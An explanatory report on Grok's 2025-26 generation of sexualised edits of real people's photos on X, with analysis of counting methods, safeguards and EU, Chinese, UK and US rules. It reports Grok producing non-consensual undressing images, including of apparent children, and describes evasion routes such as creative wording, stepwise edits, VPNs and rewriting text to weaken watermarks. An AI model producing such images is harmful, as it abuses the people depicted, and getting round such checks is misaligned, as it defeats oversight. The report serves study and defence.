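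## Controls on altered images of real people

A picture of a woman in a bikini is usually harmless, but it is abuse if a stranger made it from a photograph of her in a winter coat without her consent. The two pictures can look the same. In the best-documented failure of this kind, Grok altered photographs of people to undress them, publicly on X, for more than two weeks.

### The Grok edits

X users can ask Grok's account to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025 Elon Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click. Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate.

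Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses or musicians, and others were ordinary users. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January about a picture of herself.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that interest in Grok's image feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images, so anyone at X who judged the feature by engagement would have called it a success.

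X first limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 or 9 January (the Times gives the earlier date and the Center the later, perhaps because of time zones). According to a timeline by Futurism, the number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced explicit pictures for free. Malaysia and Indonesia responded by banning Grok, though Indonesia later lifted its ban.

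On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. It announced that Grok's X account would refuse all requests to show real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

The block came 16 days after use of the feature surged. A program can detect a fourteenfold rise in volume before anyone looks at the images, and it could have paused the feature and alerted staff. But someone has to receive the alert, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

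### How many images were sexualised

The Times and the Center both estimated how many of the pictures were sexualised. The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images of women and the other to classify whether they were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Center used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. Its staff reviewed the apparent images of children by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

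*Grok Unleashed*, a smaller study by Bouchaud for the research organisation AI Forensics, covered a slightly earlier period. Bouchaud collected 20,000 Grok images and counted people in "minimal attire".

| Subject of the count | Period | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of women (Times) | 31 December to 8 January | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
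| Sexualised images of anyone (Center) | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| People in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | No estimate |

The Times and the Center differ by 24 percentage points, and chance explains almost none of that. For a random sample of n images with a share p, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, this is 0.7 points, or about 31,000 images out of 4.6 million. The different periods do not matter much either, because Grok made only about 0.2 million images on the Center's two extra days.

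Mistakes by the Center's AI tool could matter more than sampling. The Center gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If all the tool's mistakes were false alarms, an F1 of 95% would mean a precision of about 90%, and the true share would be 59%. If they were all misses, it would be 72%. This range is about ten times as wide as the one from sampling, but even its lower end is 18 points above the Times's figure.

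Most of the gap therefore comes from definitions. The Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. The Center also counted men and children, and it classed any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's images, leaving out the men would lower its 65% to about 53%, closing half of the gap. The rest could easily be explained if the Times classed fewer swimwear pictures as sexualised.

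The figure for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, the margin of error is almost a fifth of the estimate, so the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the data don't support this, because 23,338 is a central estimate and the Center's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

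No one counted non-consensual images, and the Center's total of three million could be too high or too low as an estimate of the abuse. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person shown had agreed, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether Grok had invented the person. Its total will include some fictional people and some users who edited pictures of themselves. It leaves out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Only X has the data to produce a better estimate.

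### Whether the block held

The January restrictions changed what Grok posted in public. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that its X account largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website.

Reuters then tested Grok more systematically, with nine reporters giving it prompts that described realistic abuse. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, even when reporters said that the person had not consented. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

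The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance. The reporters also designed their prompts to expose failures, so neither rate reflects ordinary use. The comparison with other companies is more informative, because it shows that refusing these requests was technically possible. A statement that someone has not consented is also about the easiest signal for a system to detect. If Grok missed it, it would have been unlikely to recognize a lack of consent that users didn't mention.

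According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images at the time of the Reuters test, but the problem remained in the chatbot. Fixing a fault in one product often leaves it in others. If several products use the same image model, a check at the point where they all call that model will cover them all, including any the company launches later.

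Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that the new safeguards stopped some obvious requests, but users could get around them with creative wording, and Grok still undressed men. X's rule referred to "real people", so the safeguards blocked less than the rule required. Perhaps the engineers had built and tested them mainly on pictures of women, who were most of the victims.

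In June 2026, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, took the same investigation to mean that users could still make them. Hosting alone would not prove that, because a picture can stay online for months after a safeguard has stopped new ones.

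Accounts of a September investigation differ in the same way. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, and *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents this as a continuing fault. The Hungarian site PCWPlus reports that X had already restricted Grok and was now failing to control what its users posted. It is clear that the block reduced public abuse and that it had gaps in the weeks after its launch. How well it works at the end of 2026 is uncertain, and X could settle this by letting outsiders run a fixed set of test prompts every month.

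### The investigations

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Its questions included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, taken proper steps to prevent UK users from seeing non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material, and removed illegal content quickly (Ofcom, 2026). On 15 January, Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open.

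On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties on content harmful to children without making any finding on them. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom's page on the case, gives the reason. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, but this fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok, and X corrected it at once. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year but had published none by 2 December, nearly eleven months after it opened the case.

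The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X submitted a special risk report before deploying features that could seriously change those risks.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports, thinks that X failed to do the assessment. None of the three annual reports X has published mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. X may dispute this. Vergnolle described the Commission's case as still unresolved on 3 December, in the week that an EU ban on nudification apps took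 effect.

Techdirt reported in July that several people were suing xAI over such images, and that xAI was suing a user. Police have arrested people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk denied knowing of any naked underage images from Grok.

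Before the launch, the operator could have assessed the risk without much foresight, starting with what a hostile stranger could do with a photograph that somebody else had posted. Deciding which controls to build is harder. Useful controls combine three things that an operator has and that the outside researchers lacked for most of the images: the original photograph, the request and the account that made it.

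### Recognising a real person

An operator can try to detect whether an upload shows a real person. A face detector scores each region of the picture by how much it resembles a face. But a generated portrait can score as high as a passport photograph, and a photograph taken from behind may show no face, even though friends would recognise the person by a tattoo or the room.

A provenance mark can show that some portraits are generated, but many pictures have no mark, and a screenshot can remove a signed record. A safer rule is to treat every photorealistic person as real. This would prevent novelists from editing some pictures of invented characters, which seems a minor loss if the rule applies only to sexual or humiliating edits.

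Public figures need another check because a user can request images of them by name, without uploading a photo. The Center's sample included pictures of Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister. A filter based on a list of names will miss nicknames, misspellings and descriptions such as "the singer who wrote that song". The operator can also compare faces in the output with those of well-known people, but this does not protect private people, such as a user's classmate.

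Children need stricter limits than adults, so the system also has to estimate age. These estimates are least reliable for teenagers, the age group that contains the legal cutoff. An operator can allow for error by treating anyone who looks younger than 25, for example, as a child. Many adults would then be unable to edit a beach photograph of themselves.

### Classifying the requested edit

A filter can also check what change the user is asking for. Matching requests against a list of words such as "undress" and "bikini" takes little compute, but it fails in the same way as the blocklists for training data. The Center found pictures of women wearing only dental floss, plastic wrap or transparent tape, and none of those terms is suspicious by itself. A language model that reads the request together with the photograph should do better, because it can predict what the person would look like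 after the edit.

The policy has to define the prohibited result, not just give examples. A ban on "revealing clothing such as bikinis" doesn't settle whether leotards are allowed, and Grok continued to produce images of people in leotards. A more precise rule would forbid any edit that exposes more of a real person's body or makes the person look sexually available, whatever the garment is called.

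Users can also split a forbidden edit into harmless-looking steps. For example, they can ask Grok to swap a coat for a dress, then shorten the dress, then change the fabric. Each request looks mild compared with the previous picture, so the system should compare every new version with the first upload. If a user saves the edited picture and uploads it as a new one, the operator needs a way to recognise its own output, such as a provenance mark or a stored fingerprint.

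Engineers can test whether the controls protect men and women equally by using pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's sex, like the "wife" and "stranger" prompts described earlier. The test set should also include legitimate edits, such as a swimwear shop changing the colour of a swimsuit on a model it has hired, or a patient checking how a scar would look after surgery.

### Checking the finished picture

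A nudity classifier scores the output for exposed genitals, breasts and so on. It is useful against the most explicit pictures, but a bikini covers most of what it looks for. Lowering the threshold enough to catch bikinis would also block holiday photographs and pictures of swimming lessons.

An operator could instead measure how much the edit exposed. If e is the share of a person's visible body that clothing does not cover, the check would block a picture when

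e(output) − e(upload) > d

Suppose that d is 0.3. A photograph of a woman in a winter coat might have an e of 0.1, and an edited version showing her in a bikini might have an e of 0.75. The difference of 0.65 exceeds d, so the edit would be blocked. If someone replaces the background of a beach photograph that already has an e of 0.75, e doesn't change and the edit is allowed.

This would catch many of the Grok pictures but miss some. A portrait that ends at the shoulders provides no useful starting value, because the model has to invent the body. The measure also ignores poses and props. Some of the Grok pictures showed women drenched in fluid or holding sex toys, which can be degrading without exposing any skin. The operator therefore needs a separate classifier for sexual content and should block the image if either check fails.

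The Times's estimate works out to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so a check that caught 95% of them would still let 10,000 through. Refusing most of the requests before the model generates an image would reduce that number. Limiting repeated attempts would also reduce it, since a user's purpose is fairly clear after twenty blocked edits of the same woman.

### Matching faces to people who agreed

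All these checks involve guessing from the content whether the person consented. A more direct method is to ask them. People who are willing to appear in generated pictures register their faces, and the system blocks edits to pictures of anyone else.

Face recognition turns a face into a list of numbers, arranged so that two photographs of one person give similar lists. The system counts two faces as the same if their similarity passes a threshold. This works far better for checking a claimed identity than for searching a large register. Suppose that the system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If a user uploads a photograph of someone who never agreed and the system searches a register of N people, the chance of at least one false match is

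1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If a face-matching system has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching two unrelated people, checking someone who has not consented against a register of a million people who have gives a 63% chance of at least one false match. The system would then wrongly treat that person as having consented. If the user first has to name the account whose owner agreed, the system makes only one comparison and the chance falls to one in a million. Relatives and lookalikes will still cause more errors than this, because the calculation assumes unrelated faces.

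Operators also have to verify that the person being registered is present, because an abuser could otherwise register a victim's photograph. Operators can ask for a live video in which the person turns their head or reads out random numbers, though good deepfakes make such tests less reliable.

A face match proves who someone is, but not what they agreed to. Someone may be happy to appear in a friend's birthday card but would never accept a sexual picture of themselves. The consent record should therefore list who may edit the person's image and which kinds of edit are allowed, and people need to be able to withdraw consent. Some people would refuse to give a company their biometric data, so the absence of a record has to mean "no". A register of people who object would instead force every possible victim to hand over a face scan to be protected.

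### Removing nudity from the model

A developer can try to make the model unable to draw naked people. One way is to leave sexual pictures out of the training data, and Friedrich and colleagues found that data filtering worked best against nudity. If the model is already trained, engineers can use concept erasure.

Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current picture x, given a description c. This prediction is ε(x, c), and ε(x) is the prediction without a description. One method of concept erasure freezes a copy of the model and trains another copy to make this prediction whenever the description is "nudity":

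ε(x) − η[ε(x, "nudity") − ε(x)]

The bracketed term is the change that the word "nudity" makes to the prediction. Subtracting it pushes the picture away from nudity, and η sets how strongly. For example, if the word changes one number in the prediction from 2.0 to 2.5 and η is 1, the new target for that number is 1.5.

Engineers can train an image model to avoid nudity, but the training targets words they choose, so a different description or an uploaded picture may still produce a nude. The training can also make the model worse at depicting related subjects, such as medical drawings and classical sculpture, because its representations of concepts overlap. Anyone who has the model's weights can retrain it to produce nudes.

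Erasure would have done little to prevent most of the Grok pictures, because a model has to be able to draw swimwear for shops and holiday scenes. Removing people's names from its vocabulary would not have helped either, since the victim's appearance came from the uploaded photograph. Erasure is most useful for models with public weights, because anyone running a copy can switch off every filter.

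### Fingerprints of known images

The hashes that LAION used on its training data match only exact copies. Platforms can use perceptual hashes for pictures that circulate online, because these hashes stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. With a 256-bit hash, for example, a platform might count two pictures as matching if no more than 31 bits differ. Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also causes more false matches. Heavy cropping or mirroring can still prevent a match.

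A victim can stop a picture from spreading without showing it to anyone else, because their own phone can compute the picture's hash and send only that. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Hash matching finds copies of known images, so it could not have blocked Grok's edits, each of which was a new image. But the company that generates an image can store its hash immediately. One valid complaint would then be enough to find every copy on the platform.

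On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people who had saved the image's direct link could still open it. A removal tool therefore has to delete the stored file as well as the post.

Hutchinson recounts that The Times later found users still sharing child abuse material on X that authorities had already flagged. Fingerprints work well for matching known files. X may have used incomplete lists or a strict matching limit, or users may have altered the files enough to avoid a match. In any of these cases, better use of fingerprints would probably have helped more than a new AI classifier.

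### Blocking by country

A platform can estimate users' locations from their internet addresses and switch off a feature in a particular country. This is quick and lets a company obey one country's law without applying it everywhere. Ofcom pointed out in January that the UK's law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

Users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. The more serious weakness is that the block depends on the user's location, so it doesn't protect people from users in countries where it doesn't apply. Someone in a country without a relevant law can make a fake nude image of a woman in Leeds and send it to her employer. Even if X hid the image from British users, she would still have to live with its existence.

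Blocking outputs by country makes more sense for local norms, such as a ban on insulting a national symbol, than for fake nudes of real people. Fake nudes are so widely opposed that a company gains little from working out where it may still offer them. A single worldwide rule is also easier to test.

### Muse Image and the default setting

A picture can break a norm about consent even if nobody in it is undressed. In July 2026 Meta withdrew its image tool Muse Image within days of launching it because it included public Instagram accounts unless their owners opted out.

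Every filter described above could work perfectly and still allow an image that its subject objects to. For example, a stranger might generate a picture of a woman eating cake at his birthday party. A nudity classifier would not flag it, because she is fully dressed, and the request is friendly. She may still object strongly, because she made her account public so that people could see her photographs and never agreed to appear in new ones. The policy itself broke the norm by allowing the picture, so this is not under-blocking in the sense used earlier.

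Defaults matter because few people change them. Suppose 60% of account owners would refuse if asked, but only 5% of all owners find the setting and opt out. At least 55% of owners are then in the system against their wishes. If the default is "no", nobody is included against their wishes, but the 40% who wouldn't mind stay out until they opt in. That is a loss for Meta and a minor inconvenience for those owners.

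Meta's quick withdrawal suggests that the objections were serious, but it does not show how many people shared them. A survey before the launch could have measured that cheaply. It would have needed to ask people how they felt about strangers making pictures of them, because someone who enjoys making pictures of others may feel differently about appearing in them.

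## From legal duty to technical requirement

Suppose a company offers a photo-editing chatbot in the EU, China, the UK and the US. The EU bans some of the pictures it could produce. China sets pass marks for the chatbot's answers, and the UK requires the company to assess and reduce risks. The US sets a deadline for taking pictures down and conditions for selling to the government. The engineers have to turn each duty into something they can build and a test the product could fail.

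### The EU's banned outputs

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on two kinds of AI system to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. One kind generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other generates child sexual abuse material. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

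Many image models could produce such pictures, so banning every system with that ability would go too far. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban only if the system's purpose is to make this material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material.

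The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, list possible safeguards. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, limiting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. There is no figure for "sufficiently", so engineers have to design their own tests, for instance:

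| Legal wording | What to build | What to test it with |
|---|---|---|
| "identifiable natural person" | A rule that treats every photorealistic person as real | Photographs from behind, or with a tattoo but no face |
| "intimate parts" | A classifier for the body parts that the recitals name | Nudes, medical pictures, swimwear |
| "reproducible outcome" | Refusal training and request filters | Known abusive prompts, repeated in new conversations |
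| "without requiring significant technical modification" | A check on the finished picture | Slang, translations, edits split into small steps |
| "correct observed or reported misuse" | A reporting tool and staff to act on reports | The reported prompt, again, after the fix |

The safeguards must also work "reliably", which can be tested statistically. If n independent attempts produce no banned picture, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. A tester who gets no banned picture in 3,000 attempts can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. But abusers share prompts that work, so the rate in use may be higher than in the test.

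The ban is narrower than the public's objections to Grok. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly naked adults if no intimate parts show, and many of the January pictures showed women in bikinis. A company that copied the legal definition into its policy would allow pictures that many people condemned.

The ban also doesn't cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. For example, a user can brighten an existing nude or change its background. This rule resembles the earlier test of how much an edit exposes, but it counts only intimate parts and allows no increase. The provider of a system intended for intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

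In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy group, argued that providers with proper safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. It was particularly worried about the effect on open-source developers. The final text partly matches this position. A single abusive image does not put a careful provider in breach, but the provider has to anticipate jailbreaks that need only clever wording and respond to reported jailbreaks in a way that is reasonable given how it released the system. For a model with public weights, that may mean fixing the next version, since nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

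Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so for now companies have to comply without final guidance.

A legal duty is easier to turn into a technical requirement when a company has engineers and a legal department. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes undressing software that gives new users their first few pictures free and asks only for an email address. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. This broad count includes leftover search results. Eight women appeared in manipulated pictures that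 were still online, and pages about 22 members placed a link to an undressing tool beside the member's biography or portrait.

Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU, which are unlikely to run the tests in the table. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. There is some precedent, since MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 after it lost an essential service provider (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Governance of AI-Generated Content*). On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading.

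### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 risks, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to inciting people to overthrow the state. The provider builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and compares the results with fixed limits.

| Test | Smallest sample | Limit |
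|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last two limits work well together because a model can't meet both by refusing everything or by answering everything. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and on gender and health, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid these subjects altogether, the way Microsoft made Zo avoid religion.

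A model that falls short of the standard can still pass by luck when the sample has only 300 questions. A model that actually refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse will reach the 95% needed to pass in about 10.3% of samples. If its developer draws three samples and reports the best, the chance of a pass rises to about 28%. An inspector should therefore draw the sample, or at least ask for the results of every sample the developer drew.

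The exact limits also depend on imprecise judgements. The standard's first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values". A satirical limerick about the president would probably count against a chatbot, and the 95% refusal rate gives developers a reason to prevent it.

### The UK's risk assessments

The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate measures against it. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, lists what the regulator, Ofcom, will expect from a service that generates images: tests before launch, monitoring afterwards, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on altering pictures of real people, and quick removal of illegal pictures. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

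For the photograph editor, one entry in the assessment might be "a user edits a photograph of a colleague to make them appear naked". The engineers would record how likely this is, which control should stop it, the result of the latest test and who has to act if the result gets worse. An inspector can check that the entry was written before the launch and that the control exists, but people may still disagree about whether the control was proportionate.

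The Act was written around services on which people share or search for content, and some chatbots do neither. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot is entirely outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- its users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- it does not search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that fails one of these conditions is still only partly covered. A picture it makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if users can share it with other users of the chatbot or if it is pornographic. For pornographic pictures, the provider has to check users' ages.

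For this reason, Ofcom could investigate the pictures that Grok's account posted on X, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, even though the same model could produce the same picture in both places. A developer could make the illegal-content duties apply to a chatbot's pictures by adding a button for sharing them with other users, without changing the image model.

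Parliament had already dealt with part of the problem by making users criminally liable. Since 6 February, it has been a crime to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. Later in February, the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. For engineers, this means the risk assessment has to start from what the model can generate, wherever the user reaches it.

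### American deadlines and purchasing rules

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The UK has since introduced its own 48-hour rule. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU for having no fixed deadline.

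Meeting this duty depends on how quickly a platform reviews requests. If its reviewers handle 1,000 requests a day in order of arrival, they miss the two-day deadline once more than 2,000 are waiting. If a scandal brings in 4,000 requests at once, the last person waits four days. The platform can hide each picture when a request arrives and review it later, which protects victims but also lets anybody temporarily hide a lawful picture by making a false claim.

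The Act gives platforms further reason to remove pictures. It protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, and it doesn't require them to offer the person who posted it an appeal. A company that follows these incentives will therefore block too many lawful pictures. An engineer can limit the damage by measuring how many hidden pictures reviewers later restore, and by letting the person who posted a picture respond. Platforms also have 48 hours to remove a picture, and in that time it can reach everyone at a victim's school.

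The other American method is to attach conditions to government purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, much as Gemini did. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

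The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance that relies mainly on documents. Agencies have to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask about system prompts and tests for bias. An official can easily check whether these documents exist, but the guidance doesn't set a neutrality score that a model has to reach.

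Engineers could build a test from paired requests, such as a speech for and a speech against the same tax, and compare how often the model refuses or adds warnings. This would detect a model that helps only one side. It would not settle whether a balanced answer about vaccines should give both sides equal space, a question on which "truth-seeking" and "neutrality" conflict.

### Labelling duties in the EU and China

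Labelling shows how a legal duty becomes a software requirement. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed a visible label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated content. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add these marks, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

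Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, so correcting the colours of a photograph needs no mark, but adding a person to it presumably does.

Independent experts turned these four adjectives into a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The first draft proposed several layers of marking, on the grounds that no single technique was enough, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports. Companies that sign the final version promise to make marks that survive ordinary processing such as screenshots, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They must also keep existing marks on material that users upload, where feasible, and forbid users to remove marks on purpose, according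 to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can write binding rules instead.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are much more specific. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country whose nationwide rules require labels on AI content of every type in public online spaces. Under a mandatory standard, the label text on a picture must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side is long, so a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel picture needs letters at least 50 pixels tall. A video must show a label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

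The file's metadata must also identify the content as generated and name the service that made it. A platform that finds this record labels the post as AI-generated. If the record is missing but the user declares that the post is AI-generated, the platform labels it "possibly" generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the post "suspected". These grades are a sensible way to show uncertainty. Users can ask a service for a version without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labeling it, and the service must keep a log for six months.

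An engineer in China can test the visible label by counting pixels, while one in the EU first has to decide what "robust" means, including which screenshots, crops and compression levels a mark should survive. The Chinese test is easier to apply, but a user can still crop the label off an image that passes.

### Signed metadata

The most widely supported format for provenance records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. When the photograph editor finishes a picture, it takes four steps:

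1. It writes a record, called a manifest, of which tool made the picture and what it changed.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, the kind of short fingerprint that LAION used to find known files, and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. It attaches the signed manifest to the file, with a certificate that contains the matching public key.

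Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the public key to check the signature. Changing a pixel makes the hashes differ, and changing the manifest makes the signature check fail. Forging a valid record would require the company's secret key.

Removing the manifest is far easier. A user can delete it with free software, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. Some platforms also discard metadata when they compress uploads. A missing manifest is therefore almost no evidence of where a file came from, although a valid one is strong evidence.

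A watermark in the pixels can survive some of this because it is part of the picture. Developers can combine a watermark with a manifest by hiding a short code in the image that links to a stored copy of the manifest.

### Statistical watermarks in text

Text copied from a chatbot loses its metadata, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to randomly split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely.

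For example, "big" and "large" might each have a 50% chance, with "big" on the green list. Adding 2 to the model's raw score for "big" multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%. Readers won't notice, because either word fits. But if the model is 99% sure that the next word is "Paris" and "Paris" is red, giving the same boost to the alternatives still leaves "Paris" at about 93%. Texts with few free choices, such as lists of facts or computer code, therefore carry a weak mark.

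To check a text, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green words. Ordinary text should contain a share γ of them, where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. If g of T words are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green words, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. With T = 200 words, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, the surplus is 30 and the typical deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 90,000 tries.

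The detector's score depends heavily on the length of the text. If 65% of the words are green, z equals 0.3√T for a text of T words, so the detector needs about 178 words to reach a score of 4. The messages that hurt people most are often only about 25 words long, and an insult of that length would score only 1.5, which unmarked text often does too.

Rewriting also weakens the mark. Each word's list depends on the word before it, so replacing one word affects both its own check and the next word's. If someone replaces 30% of the words at random, only about 49% of neighbouring pairs stay intact (0.7 × 0.7). The expected number of green words in the example falls from 130 to about 115, and z falls to 2.1.

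A lower threshold would catch more rewritten text but also wrongly flag more human writing. Even at a threshold of 4, a platform that checked 10 million human posts a day would wrongly label about 320 of them as AI-written. Such a score is a reasonable way to estimate how much of a website is AI-generated, but it is weak grounds for punishing a student.

Someone also has to hold the key, and if only the developer has it, outsiders depend on the developer to check a text. Giving everyone the key would let anyone rewrite a text until the mark disappears, or write abuse with enough green words to make it look like the output of someone else's chatbot.

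### What marks cannot do

All these methods work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. The program that favours green words is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. The absence of a mark therefore cannot prove that a human made something.

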